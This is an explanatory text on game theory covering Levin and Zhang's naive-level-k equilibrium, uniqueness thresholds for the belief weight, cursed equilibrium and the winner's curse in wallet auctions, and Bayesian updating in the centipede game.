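With independent draws, a sophisticated player in effect faces opponents who each follow the blend λσⱼ⁰ + (1 − λ)σⱼ. The transformed game still has finitely many strategies, so Nash's theorem applies again.

Blends of this kind also appear in the theory of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which players have a tiny chance of choosing each strategy by mistake. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem to find an equilibrium for each of a series of ever smaller perturbations, then studies the limit. An NLK equilibrium with uniform naive play and independent draws resembles one stage of that process, with λ as the chance of a mistake, except that λ is fixed and can be large.

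In a Bayesian game, each player privately learns her type, such as what a prize is worth to her, before she chooses an action. If there are finitely many types and actions, we can treat a plan that gives an action for each type as a single strategy. A player with two actions and three possible types has eight such plans. Naive players in Levin and Zhang's model ignore their type, which is one particular way of choosing randomly among the plans. The game is again finite, so it has an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a player's action must be best for each of her types that can occur, since otherwise she could improve her plan by changing that action.

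Players may need to mix in Bayesian games too. Levin and Zhang define the Bayesian case in words as an NLK equilibrium of the game over plans, which allows mixing. But their formula gives each type a single action, and if we take it literally, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, rock-paper-scissors with one type per player is a finite Bayesian game, and no pair of pure choices is an equilibrium for any λ below 1.

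Their existence result also covers games with moves in turn, where beliefs change during play and the proof needs more than this.

### How large must the belief weight be for a single equilibrium?

When λ is high, a sophisticated player cares mostly about how her strategy does against naive opponents and less about what other sophisticated players do. If λ is high enough, their strategies may not affect her choice at all.

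To find that point, suppose player i has a single best response to naive play, aᵢ, and every other strategy earns at least δ less against naive opponents. Suppose also that no other strategy can beat aᵢ by more than D, whatever the opponents do. In the transformed game, switching away from aᵢ costs at least λδ and gains at most (1 − λ)D. So aᵢ is strictly better than anything else if

$$\lambda\delta>(1-\lambda)D,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \lambda>\frac{D}{D+\delta}.$$

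If this holds for every player, they all play their best response to naive play, and there is no other equilibrium.

In chicken, Hawk earns 35 against a coin-tosser and Dove earns 25, so δ is 10. Dove earns at most 20 more than Hawk, when the opponent plays Hawk, so D is 20. The bound is 20/30, or two thirds, as we found by solving the game.

The money request game gives another check. Against uniform naive play, asking for 19 earns 21 on average, and the next best requests, 18 and 20, each earn 20, so δ is 1. The most that any request can gain over asking for 19 is 19 dollars, when the opponent asks for 19 and the player asks for 18. The bound is therefore 19/20, the same value at which Levin and Zhang find that sophisticated players start always asking for 19.

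The bound can also be higher than necessary. If naive players always ask for 20, a player gets 39 by asking for 19 and 20 by asking for 20, her next best request. Then δ and D are both 19 and the bound is 0.5, but the true threshold is 0.475. The bound is too high because it combines two different deviations: the smallest loss comes from switching to 20, and the largest gain from switching to 18. A switch to 18 loses 21 against naive players and gains at most 19 against sophisticated ones, so its threshold is 19/40, or 0.475. Checking each alternative strategy separately gives a sharper bound with little extra work.

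With independent draws, a simple version of the bound replaces λ with the probability that *all* the opponents are naive, which is λ² with two opponents and λ⁹ with nine. In the three-player stag hunt, where Hare is the best response to naive play, the original bound gives the correct threshold of 0.533 for a common draw. The version for independent draws gives 0.73, although Hare is the only equilibrium strategy whenever λ is above 0.451. The 0.73 threshold is too high because the bound allows for the full gain D whenever at least one opponent is sophisticated, but in this game a player needs two sophisticated opponents to be sure of that gain.

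A game can also have a single equilibrium at belief weights below the bound. Levin and Zhang find only one equilibrium in the money request game at every λ. When two strategies tie as the best response to naive play, δ is 0 and the bound can't establish uniqueness. Rock-paper-scissors has such a tie but still has a single equilibrium for every λ below 1. The game in which two drivers choose a side of the road also has a tie, since an opponent who picks at random gives a driver no reason to prefer either side, and it has three equilibria for every λ below 1.

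### Naive players can add equilibria

Raising the belief weight removes equilibria in chicken, but it can create them in other games. The table shows the row player's payoffs in a symmetric game with three strategies.

| | Steady | Trap | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Trap** | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| **Blunder** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Blunder is strictly dominated, so no sophisticated player chooses it. Once Blunder is eliminated, Steady always beats Trap, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose Steady. But naive players who choose uniformly at random sometimes choose Blunder, and against them Trap earns 3.67 on average while Steady earns 2.

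When λ is below 0.375, Steady is still the only equilibrium, and when λ is above about 0.545, Trap is the only one. Between these values, there is an equilibrium where both players choose Steady, one where both choose Trap, and a mixed one. Trap earns 2 less than Steady against a Steady opponent but only 1 less against a Trap opponent. In this range, the expected profit from blunders covers the smaller shortfall but not the larger one.

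There is a general reason why a belief weight alone cannot tell us how many equilibria to expect. For any λ below 1, we can run the transformation backwards. Choose any payoffs v that we would like the transformed game to have, and under a common draw let

$$u_i(s)=\frac{v_i(s)-\lambda\,v_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}^0)}{1-\lambda}.$$

Averaging both sides over naive play gives uᵢ(sᵢ, σ⁰₋ᵢ) = vᵢ(sᵢ, σ⁰₋ᵢ), so each strategy has the same expected payoff against naive opponents in both games. Substituting this into the definition of the transformed game gives back v. With independent draws, the same step works if we apply it once for each opponent.

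Suppose we want a game that has the equilibria of ordinary chicken when λ is 0.5. The formula gives these payoffs for the row player:

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 35 | 15 |
| **Hawk** | 105 | −35 |

Averaging each payoff with its row's mean, which is 25 for Dove and 35 for Hawk, gives the payoffs of ordinary chicken. Sophisticated players with a λ of 0.5 therefore have the usual three equilibria in this game, including the one in which they play Dove one third of the time.

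So any pattern of Nash equilibria in a finite game can also occur with NLK equilibria, at any λ below 1, but the payoffs may have to be extreme. To reproduce the equilibria of ordinary chicken at a λ of 0.99, the payoffs have to range from −3,465 to 3,535, while the payoff difference between Hawk and Dove against a coin-tosser stays at 10. These larger payoffs also raise the uniqueness bound, to about 0.997.

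### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The backwards transformation also shows that NLK equilibria are at least as hard to compute as Nash equilibria. If we had a fast method for finding NLK equilibria at some fixed λ below 1, we could find the Nash equilibria of any game by using the formula to build a second game whose NLK equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the first, and applying the method to the second game. NLK equilibria are also no harder to compute, because any method for finding Nash equilibria works on the transformed game.

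Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which Gui and Taşkesen give as one reason to look for alternatives. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path from a known starting point must lead to one, but the path may be too long to follow in practice. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the result applies to computing close approximations.

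Ganzfried proves that computing a safe equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, by adding a terrible strategy for each player. Hostile opponents always choose it because it does the most damage, while the rational players play the original game among themselves.

These results describe the worst case. When λ is 1, a sophisticated player only has to compare average payoffs against naive play. The problem is just as easy when λ is above the uniqueness bound. The small games in most experiments are manageable at any λ.

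### Games with infinitely many strategies

Prices, bids and guesses can often take any value in a range, which gives players infinitely many strategies. Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to cover such cases. *No fixed-point guarantee of Nash equilibrium in quantum games* (2016) explains that his version can establish Nash equilibria even when the strategy sets are uncountably infinite. The usual conditions are that each strategy set is closed and bounded and that payoffs are continuous, so that a small change in anyone's choice has only a small effect. The transformed payoffs are averages of the original payoffs, so they are continuous if the originals are. An NLK equilibrium in mixed strategies therefore exists under these conditions.

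Pure equilibria are harder to guarantee. For Nash equilibrium, a common approach is to assume that each player's payoff has a single peak as she varies her own choice. In an NLK equilibrium, however, a player maximizes an average of her payoffs against naive and sophisticated play, and this average can have two peaks, one near her best response to each. A game can then have a pure Nash equilibrium but only mixed NLK equilibria. This can't happen if payoffs are concave in the player's own choice, because an average of concave functions is concave.

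The guessing game, which economists also call the beauty contest, doesn't have continuous payoffs. Levin and Zhang study a version with three players, in which the target is 70 per cent of the average and the closest guess wins a prize worth 1, shared equally in a tie. Suppose players can guess any real number from 0 to 100. Against two naive opponents, the best guess is about 28.57, which wins about 70 per cent of the time.

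Under a common draw, if all sophisticated players guess the same positive number, each gets a third of the prize when three of them meet. A player who guesses slightly lower wins all of it, because the target is below all three guesses. This raises her expected payoff by two thirds of 1 − λ. The lower guess may reduce her chances against naive opponents, but she can make that loss as small as she likes. So sophisticated players cannot all make the same positive guess in a pure equilibrium. If the others guess 28.57 or less, she wants the largest number below their guess. No such number exists, so she has no best response and Kakutani's first condition fails.

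Levin and Zhang conclude that there is no pure solution for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, but all sophisticated players guessing 0 is an equilibrium when λ is low enough, since nobody can undercut 0. If the other sophisticated players guess 0, a player who also guesses 0 gets a third of the prize against two of them and beats two naive opponents 12.5 per cent of the time. The best alternative is 28.57, which wins nothing against two zeros but beats two naive opponents 69.6 per cent of the time. Guessing 0 is at least as good as this alternative for λ up to 7/19, or about 0.37.

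Levin and Zhang use independent draws for this game, which complicates the argument for positive guesses because a sophisticated player may meet one naive and one sophisticated opponent. If the naive opponent guesses more than about 2.3 times the sophisticated guess, the target is above the sophisticated guess, and a player breaks the tie in her favour by guessing slightly higher. For example, with a λ of 0.9 and a shared guess of 20, undercutting lowers her expected payoff.

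Even so, one of the two small moves always raises her expected winnings. When she meets one opponent of each kind, the two moves change her winnings by equal and opposite amounts. When all three players are sophisticated, going lower gains two thirds of the prize and going higher loses only one third. The expected changes from the two moves therefore have a positive sum, so at least one is a gain and no shared positive guess is an equilibrium. A shared guess of 0 is an equilibrium only for λ up to 0.25, because above that a tiny positive guess does better.

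Levin and Zhang conjecture that, at higher belief weights, sophisticated players mix over a range of guesses up to 28.57. They call the calculation "a computational nightmare" and don't do it. Glicksberg's theorem can't be used to confirm the conjecture because the payoffs jump at ties.

A more general result does apply. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies*, prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use an unusual kind of randomisation. A player could then be certain to guess below 20 and, for any given number less than 20, certain to guess above it. No ordinary probability distribution has this property, so it is hard to say what number a person following such a strategy would write down.

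Experiments avoid this difficulty by restricting guesses to whole numbers, which makes the game finite and so guarantees an equilibrium. Because a player can no longer undercut by an arbitrarily small amount, Levin and Zhang note that a positive guess such as 28 can be a pure equilibrium when λ is very close to 1. They suggest allowing only multiples of ten, which makes undercutting less attractive. With a common draw and naive guesses spread evenly over the whole range, everyone guessing 30 is then an equilibrium once λ reaches about 0.93.

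## What changes when players have private information?

In chicken, both players know the payoffs and are unsure only of what the other will do. In an auction for an oil field, each company also has its own private survey of the amount of oil. A rival's bid is evidence about that amount if it depends on the rival's survey, but not if it is chosen at random. The belief weight λ therefore also affects how much a sophisticated player should learn from what others do.

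### The Bayesian definition

Let θᵢ be player i's type, the private information she learns before choosing an action. Naive players ignore theirs. In the Bayesian version of NLK that Levin and Zhang define, every action sᵢ that a sophisticated player of type θᵢ uses must maximise

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\Big[\lambda\,u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}^0;\theta_i,\theta_{-i})+(1-\lambda)\,u_i\big(s_i,\sigma_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i});\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\big)\Big],$$

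where p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) is the probability of the others' types given her own. In the first term, what the others do is unrelated to what they know. In the second, their actions depend on their types, so she can learn from them.

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) illustrates the effect with a used-car example. A car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and only the seller knows which. A lemon is worth nothing to anyone. A good car is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The price is $1,000, and the sale goes ahead if both agree.

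A sophisticated seller agrees only if the car is a lemon. A naive seller tosses a coin, so the buyer learns nothing about the car from his agreement. Each type agrees half the time, so the probability that a seller who agrees is naive is still λ. Half of the naive sellers' cars are good, which makes the car worth 1,500λ dollars to the buyer on average. She should buy if λ is above two thirds.

### The winner's curse

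The losing bidders in an auction may have bid less than the winner because they had worse news about the prize. Bidders who overlook this tend to pay too much, which is known as the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers described it in 1971, after noticing that oil companies were earning surprisingly little on leases they had won at auction.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates it with Paul Klemperer's wallet game. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only what is in their own. An auctioneer sells the two wallets together, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice has $30. She adds the $50 that Bob has on average and bids $80. If Bob uses the same rule, she wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases he has $15 on average, so she pays an average of $65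 for wallets that hold an average of $45.

Some bidders profit from this rule. A winner with $80 in her wallet makes $30 on average, and two bidders who both use the rule make a profit overall. The profit disappears with more bidders. Suppose each bidder adds $50 for every other wallet. The winner then loses money on average if the second-fullest wallet holds more than $50 on average. With three bidders, the second-fullest wallet is the middle one, which holds $50 on average, so winners break even. With four, it holds $60 on average, and winners lose $10. Eyster and Rabin prove that, when bidders' estimates of the value are symmetrically distributed, an average loss of this kind requires at least four bidders.

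### Solving the wallet game with naive rivals

The earlier auction for a prize worth the sum of two private numbers is also a wallet game. The numbers, or signals, are x and y, and each is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 4. Levin and Zhang solve the game with naive bidders who are equally likely to bid any amount from 2 to 8, the lowest and highest possible values of the prize.

Since the winner pays the loser's bid, a small change in a player's bid matters only if the two bids are almost equal. She should therefore bid what the prize would be worth to her if her rival had made the same bid.

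If that rival is naive, his bid gives her no information about his signal, so she expects the prize to be worth x + 2.5. If he is sophisticated and uses the same bidding rule, an equal bid means an equal signal, and the prize is worth 2x. Let q be the probability that a rival who ties with her is naive. Her bid is then

$$b(x)=q(x+2.5)+(1-q)\,2x=(2-q)\,x+2.5\,q.$$

To find q, we need to know how likely each kind of rival is to make a given bid. Naive bids are spread evenly over a range of 6. Sophisticated bids are spread evenly over a range of d = b(4) − b(1), which is 6 − 3q. By Bayes' rule,

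$$q=\frac{\lambda/6}{\lambda/6+(1-\lambda)/d}.$$

Substituting d = 6 − 3q gives a quadratic equation,

$$\lambda d^2+3(2-3\lambda)d-36(1-\lambda)=0.$$

(The appendix of the preprint prints d = 1 − 3q, but its quadratic equation and its table of bids both require 6 − 3q.)

When λ is 0.75, the equation simplifies to d² − d − 12 = 0, so d is 4 and q is two thirds. A sophisticated player bids 4x/3 + 5/3. The table gives the solution for other belief weights.

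| λ | q | Bid | Bid if x = 1 | Bid if x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0 | 2x | 2 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.77x + 0.57 | 2.34 | 7.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.56x + 1.10 | 2.66 | 7.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.33x + 1.67 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.16x + 2.10 | 3.26 | 6.74 |
| 1 (level 1) | 1 | x + 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Players with low signals bid more as λ rises, and players with high signals bid less. A player with a signal of 2.5 always bids 5, so her bid contains no information about λ.

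Between the two extremes, q is lower than λ because sophisticated bids fall in a narrower range, which makes a tie with a sophisticated rival relatively more likely. When choosing her bid, a player can therefore give a lot of weight to the possibility that her rival is sophisticated, even if she is fairly sure he is naive.

We should also check bids outside the sophisticated range, since only naive players make them. When λ is 0.75, these are bids below 3 or above 7. A player who knows her rival is naive values the prize at between 3.5 and 6.5, depending on her signal. She therefore wants to beat every bid below 3 and lose to every bid above 7, and her equilibrium bid already does both.

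When both bidders are sophisticated, mistakenly believing that the rival may be naive reduces the winner's average profit, from 1 when λ is 0 to 0.67 when λ is 0.75.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin explain the winner's curse without naive players. In their model, everyone correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the size of the mistake.

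Let σ̄₋ᵢ be the others' average behaviour, taken over all the types they might be, given player i's own type. A profile σ* is a χ-cursed equilibrium if every action that a player uses maximises

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\sum_{s_{-i}}\big[\chi\,\bar\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i}\mid\theta_i)+(1-\chi)\,\sigma_{-i}^*(s_{-i}\mid\theta_{-i})\big]\,u_i(s_i,s_{-i};\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

When χ is 0, this is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When χ is 1, the player is fully cursed and learns nothing about others' information from their actions.

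As with NLK, we can solve the model by changing the payoffs and looking for an ordinary equilibrium. The new payoff gives weight 1 − χ to the true payoff and weight χ to its average over the other players' types. In the wallet game, a player with signal x therefore acts as if the prize were worth (1 − χ)(x + y) + χ(x + 2.5). In a symmetric equilibrium, she bids this amount with y set equal to x:

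$$b(x)=(2-\chi)\,x+2.5\,\chi.$$

This is the NLK bid with χ in place of q. A λ of 0.75 and a χ of two thirds give the same bids, so no amount of data from this auction alone could separate them. Christopher Avery and John Kagel ran the auction as an experiment. For their experienced bidders, Levin and Zhang estimate a λ of 0.75, and Eyster and Rabin, using a somewhat different method, estimate a χ of 0.63.

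The mistake can have a large effect when the bidders differ. Suppose the prize is worth 1 more to one bidder than to the other, and both know it. Cohen and Li (2026) explain in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the favoured bidder then always wins in any well-behaved Nash equilibrium. The other bidder reasons that if she wins, her rival's signal must have been very low, so she bids cautiously. Her caution makes winning safer for the favoured bidder, who bids more aggressively, which makes the other bidder even more cautious.

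Cursed bidders only partly follow this reasoning. The favoured bidder loses only when the other bidder's signal is more than 1/χ higher, so the favoured bidder wins about 88 per cent of the time if χ is two thirds and 78 per cent if χ is 1. In the experiment, favoured bidders won 62 to 71 per cent of auctions.

### When do the two weights differ?

With one opponent and independent private information, a χ-cursed equilibrium is an NLK equilibrium with λ = χ in which naive players copy the average behaviour of sophisticated players. In NLK, the fixed naive strategy need not match this average.

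The two happen to match in the used-car example. Sophisticated sellers agree to sell half the time, as coin-tossers do, so a cursed buyer buys when χ is above two thirds, the same threshold as for λ.

They don't match in an example from Cohen and Li. A market is good with probability three quarters and bad otherwise. An expert knows which it is and joins only if it is good. An outsider who doesn't know has to decide whether to enter. Entering earns her 1 if the expert joins. If the expert stays away, entering loses her 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one.

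The expert stays away only when the market is bad, so entering is worth 0.75 − 1.25, or −0.5, to the outsider. A fully cursed outsider correctly expects the expert to stay away a quarter of the time, but thinks she would lose only 2 on average when that happens. She values entry at 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25, and enters. A partially cursed outsider enters if χ is above two thirds.

An NLK player stays out at every λ. If a naive expert decides by tossing a coin, entering is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, which is also −0.5. She would behave like a cursed player only if she expected naive experts to join three quarters of the time.

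How the analyst describes random play can matter just as much. In a takeover game, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, who knows its exact value. It is worth 50 per cent more to a buyer, who doesn't know the value and makes a single offer. Owners accept offers above their own value, so at any price b, the companies for sale are worth 0.75b to the buyer on average. She should therefore offer 0, but a fully cursed buyer offers 37.5.

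"Uniformly random" could reasonably describe naive owners who toss a coin whatever the offer, or naive owners who pick a random minimum price between 0 and 100. If they toss a coin, a higher offer doesn't make them more likely to sell, and an NLK buyer offers 0 at every λ. If they pick a minimum price, they accept higher offers more often, and the NLK offer is the same as the cursed one with χ = λ, which is 30 when λ is 0.5 and 37.5 when λ is 1.

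The concepts also differ in games without private information. In chicken, a player has nothing to infer from her opponent's action, so cursed equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium for every χ. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursedness also makes no difference when a player would learn nothing about her own payoffs from knowing the others' types, as in an auction where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her. The belief weight, by contrast, can change behaviour in both settings.

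Eyster and Rabin also show that any Nash equilibrium in which players ignore their own information is a cursed equilibrium for every χ. For example, in the wallet game, one bidder can always bid 8 while the other always bids 2. The second bidder can't profit from outbidding the first, and the first pays only 2. NLK rules out this equilibrium for any λ above 0, just as it rules out enormous bids when bidders know what the prize is worth to them.

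Cursed players are always right about how often each action occurs, whereas NLK players can be wrong when λ differs from the actual share ρ.

### Do people hold wrong beliefs or draw wrong inferences?

An NLK player draws correct conclusions from a belief about her opponents that may be wrong. Eyster and Rabin see a cursed player as failing to think through how other people use what they know. We could also describe a cursed player as believing that others sometimes ignore their information, but Eyster and Rabin don't find this description compelling.

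Experiments that remove doubt about the opponent's strategy support their view. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman ran the takeover game with a computer as the seller, and buyers knew its strategy, so a belief in naive sellers should not have affected their offers. When the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller, the best offer was 3.00 and the fully cursed offer was 3.56, but buyers offered 3.78 on average. When it was worth between 0.50 and 1.00, the best offer was 1.00 and the fully cursed offer was 0.81, but buyers offered 0.74 on average.

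Cohen and Li describe two further experiments. L. Nagel, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa had people bid against computer players that copied their own past behaviour, and the results count against the idea that the curse comes from wrong beliefs about others. Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the seller with a card that the bidder turned over, and people still bid too much. Most of the overbidding disappeared when Charness and Levin presented a simpler version of the task as a choice between lotteries. The overbidding against a card is a problem for cursed equilibrium too, since people make the same mistake with no other player, and a bigger problem for an explanation based on λ, which has no meaning without an opponent.

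Critics also object that cursed equilibrium combines a mistake in reasoning with accurate knowledge of how others behave. One might expect players with enough experience to know how often each bid occurs to notice that they keep losing money. The economist Drew Fudenberg argued in 2006 that the curse is real but not an equilibrium phenomenon, because it usually weakens with experience. Eyster and Rabin had suggested that the combination could last if new bidders saw the bids from past auctions but didn't find out what the prizes were worth. They doubted that a similar explanation would work for values of χ between 0 and 1.

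Cohen and Li respond by dropping the requirement of equilibrium while still assuming that players make the cursed mistake. For each type, they repeatedly eliminate every action that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the opponents' remaining actions. In the market-entry example, entering is the outsider's only surviving action. In games where higher actions by one player encourage higher actions by others, the highest surviving actions form a cursed equilibrium, and so do the lowest. In other games the method can be much more permissive, and it allows some bets that both cursed equilibrium and ordinary rational reasoning rule out.

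They also find that in a two-player game, the actions that survive the first round are exactly those that are best responses to some naive strategy that ignores private information. So a sophisticated player with a λ of 1 always acts like a cursed player with some belief about how often each action occurs. A level-2 player does not, because she draws correct inferences from the behaviour of level-1 players, who do use their information.

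*The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Miettinen, 2009) shows that a partially cursed equilibrium is a special case of a model in which players group situations together and know only the average behaviour in each group. Chen and colleagues design auctions in which cursed bidders never pay more than the prize is worth. In Alice and Bob's wallet game, if the seller also cannot pay out money, the best such auction sells the wallets only when the loser's wallet holds at least $50, because then the winner hasn't overestimated it.

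The original definition has a gap when players move in turn. Eyster and Rabin point out that their players underestimate how others' actions depend on private types, but fully understand how those actions depend on earlier moves that only the others saw. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages.

In Cohen and Li's extension, *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players learn from events they have observed but neglect what they would learn from hypothetical ones. For a rising-price auction in which bidders can see when others drop out, the model predicts that the winner's average profit approaches zero as the number of bidders grows, whereas the original version allows large losses.

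## What changes when players move in turn and learn from each other's moves?

Bidders in a sealed auction act once and at the same time. When players take turns, each move is also evidence about the player who made it, so a sophisticated player can revise her belief about whether her opponent is naive during the game.

### Updating the belief

We can draw a game with moves in turn as a tree. Each point where someone has to move is a node, and Levin and Zhang assume that everyone sees all the earlier moves. The belief weight λ is now only the belief that a sophisticated player starts with. When the game reaches a node h, she uses Bayes' rule to work out a new probability that her opponent is naive:

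$$\mu(h)=\frac{\lambda P^0(h)}{\lambda P^0(h)+(1-\lambda)P^*(h)}.$$

Here P⁰(h) is the probability that a naive opponent would have made the moves that lead to h, and P*(h) is the same probability for a sophisticated opponent. In equilibrium, at every node where a sophisticated player moves, her strategy for the rest of the game must maximise

$$\mu(h)\,u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^0\mid h)+(1-\mu(h))\,u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^*\mid h),$$

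where "| h" means that we calculate expected payoffs from h onwards. This is the original NLK condition with μ(h) in place of λ, applied at each node instead of once.

This formula assumes a common draw. With independent draws, a player would keep a separate belief about each opponent.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. In the version that Levin and Zhang solve, players A and B alternate, each choosing to take a pot of money or pass. The pot starts at $5 and doubles with every pass. A player who takes gets 80 per cent of it, the other player gets 20 per cent, and the game ends. If B passes on the sixth turn, the pot doubles once more and the game ends with A getting the 80 per cent.

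| Node | Who moves | A's payoff if the mover takes | B's payoff if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | A | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | B | 32 | 128 |
| B passes at node 6 | – | 256 | 64 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. At node 6, B prefers 128 to 64, so he takes. At node 5, A expects this and prefers 64 to 32, so she takes. The same reasoning applies at every earlier node, so A takes $4 at the start, although both players would earn far more if they passed a few times. In most experiments, few people take at the start.

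Naive players take or pass with equal probability at every node. A sophisticated player's choice depends on how likely her opponent is to pass. Suppose she can take x now. If she passes and her opponent then takes, she gets half of x. If he passes too, she can get 4x at her next turn (or, for A at node 5, when the game ends). Passing is therefore better if the chance that he will pass is above one seventh.

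At node 6, only a naive B passes, and he does so half the time. So A passes at node 5 if she believes B is naive with probability above two sevenths.

### Solving it when λ is 0.5

We can start by assuming that sophisticated players pass at every node before the fifth. A naive B passes at both node 2 and node 4 only a quarter of the time, so by node 5 A's belief that he is naive has fallen from 0.5 to

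$$\frac{0.5\times0.25}{0.5\times0.25+0.5}=0.2.$$

This is below two sevenths, so she takes. At node 4, B also believes with probability 0.2 that A is naive. If a sophisticated A would take at node 5, the chance that A passes there is only 0.1. This is below one seventh, so B should take.

But if a sophisticated B always takes at node 4, any B who passes there must be naive. A would then pass at node 5, so a sophisticated B could pass at node 4, be mistaken for a naive player, and collect 128 at node 6. A sophisticated B can therefore neither always take nor always pass at node 4, and there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

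In the mixed equilibrium, B at node 4 and A at node 5 each take just often enough to leave the other indifferent.

- **B at node 4:** if a sophisticated B takes with probability x, A's belief at node 5 is 0.125/(0.125 + 0.5(1 − x)). Setting this equal to two sevenths gives x = 0.375.
- **A at node 5:** if a sophisticated A takes with probability y, the chance that B's opponent passes is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8(1 − y). Setting this equal to one seventh gives y = 0.946.

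At the first three nodes, the chance that the opponent passes next is well above one seventh, so sophisticated players always pass there.

The table gives the probability that a sophisticated player takes if the game reaches each node, from Levin and Zhang's calculations.

| λ | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 1 |
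| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.879 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.946 | 1 |
| Above 8/13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is level-1 play, in which everyone passes until B takes at node 6. It is an equilibrium if A assigns probability above 2/7 to B being naive after seeing him pass twice. A sophisticated B always passes up to that point, so the probability she assigns is (λ/4)/(λ/4 + 1 − λ), which is above 2/7 when λ is above 8/13, or about 0.615.

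This threshold depends on what random play means. Tossing a coin at each node amounts to choosing evenly among all complete plans, including plans for nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A naive B might instead choose evenly among four options: taking at node 2, at node 4, at node 6, or never. He would then reach node 5 half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and the threshold for level-1 play would fall from 8/13 to 4/9. With λ at 0.5, sophisticated players would then pass all the way to node 6.

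### Longer games

A longer game makes passing more attractive at the start and less attractive near the end.

Near the end, each pass is further evidence that the opponent is not tossing a coin. In a game with twenty nodes, A has seen her opponent pass nine times by her last move, and sophisticated players pass all the way to the last node only if λ is above 0.995. A level-1 player, by contrast, passes at that point however long the game has lasted, because players in the level-k model never revise their beliefs. Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* lets players learn from earlier plays of the game, but not from earlier moves in the current one.

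Even a very small λ is enough to make a sophisticated A pass at the first node. When A is indifferent, the overall chance that B passes next is 1/7. A naive B passes half the time, so a pass multiplies A's belief that B is naive by 3.5. For that belief to reach 2/7 at node 5, it must be 4/49 at node 3 and 8/343 at node 1. In the six-node game, a sophisticated A therefore always passes at the first node if λ is above 8/343, or about 2.3 per cent. In a game with 2N nodes, the threshold is (2/7)ᴺ, which is about four in a million for twenty nodes.

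### Does an equilibrium exist?

We can prove Levin and Zhang's existence result for games with moves in turn by replacing the naive players with chance events. The game begins with a chance move that determines who is naive. Sophisticated players don't see whether anyone else is naive. A chance move with the probabilities in σ⁰ then replaces each move a naive player would make. This leaves an ordinary finite game among sophisticated players who have incomplete information about one another.

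Nature's probabilities have to give every sophisticated player the right initial belief. With two players, or with independent draws, Nature makes each player naive with probability λ. For a common draw with three or more players, Nature makes either everyone sophisticated or only one player sophisticated and the rest naive. With three players, this gives four possible outcomes, because any one of the three could be the only sophisticated player. If λ is 0.5, the four are equally likely, and each sophisticated player assigns probability 0.5 to the others all being naive. As in the earlier proofs, the construction does not use the actual share ρ.

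The solution concept we need is sequential equilibrium, from Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Sequential Equilibria*. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has a belief about how the game reached the current point, and her strategy is optimal from there on given that belief. This must hold even at points that the equilibrium strategies never reach. At points they do reach, beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. At other points, beliefs must be limits of those that Bayes' rule would give if every player used every move with some positive probability (Kreps and Ramey 1987, *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*).

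Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium if players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember their own moves and what they have seen. Halpern and Pass (2022) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that the original definition covers only games with perfect recall. Levin and Zhang assume perfect recall, so a sequential equilibrium of the game with Nature's move gives the equilibrium they need.

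### Beliefs at nodes that nobody should reach

If no type of opponent would make the moves that lead to a node, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero there. The analyst then has some freedom to choose the belief, and the choice can affect the equilibrium.

Naive players who toss coins remove most of this freedom. A naive player could have made any move, so Bayes' rule always gives a belief about whether the opponent is naive. If a sophisticated player would never have made the opponent's move, the opponent must be naive. This is why A had to conclude at node 5 that the opponent was naive when we tried to make sophisticated players always take at node 4.

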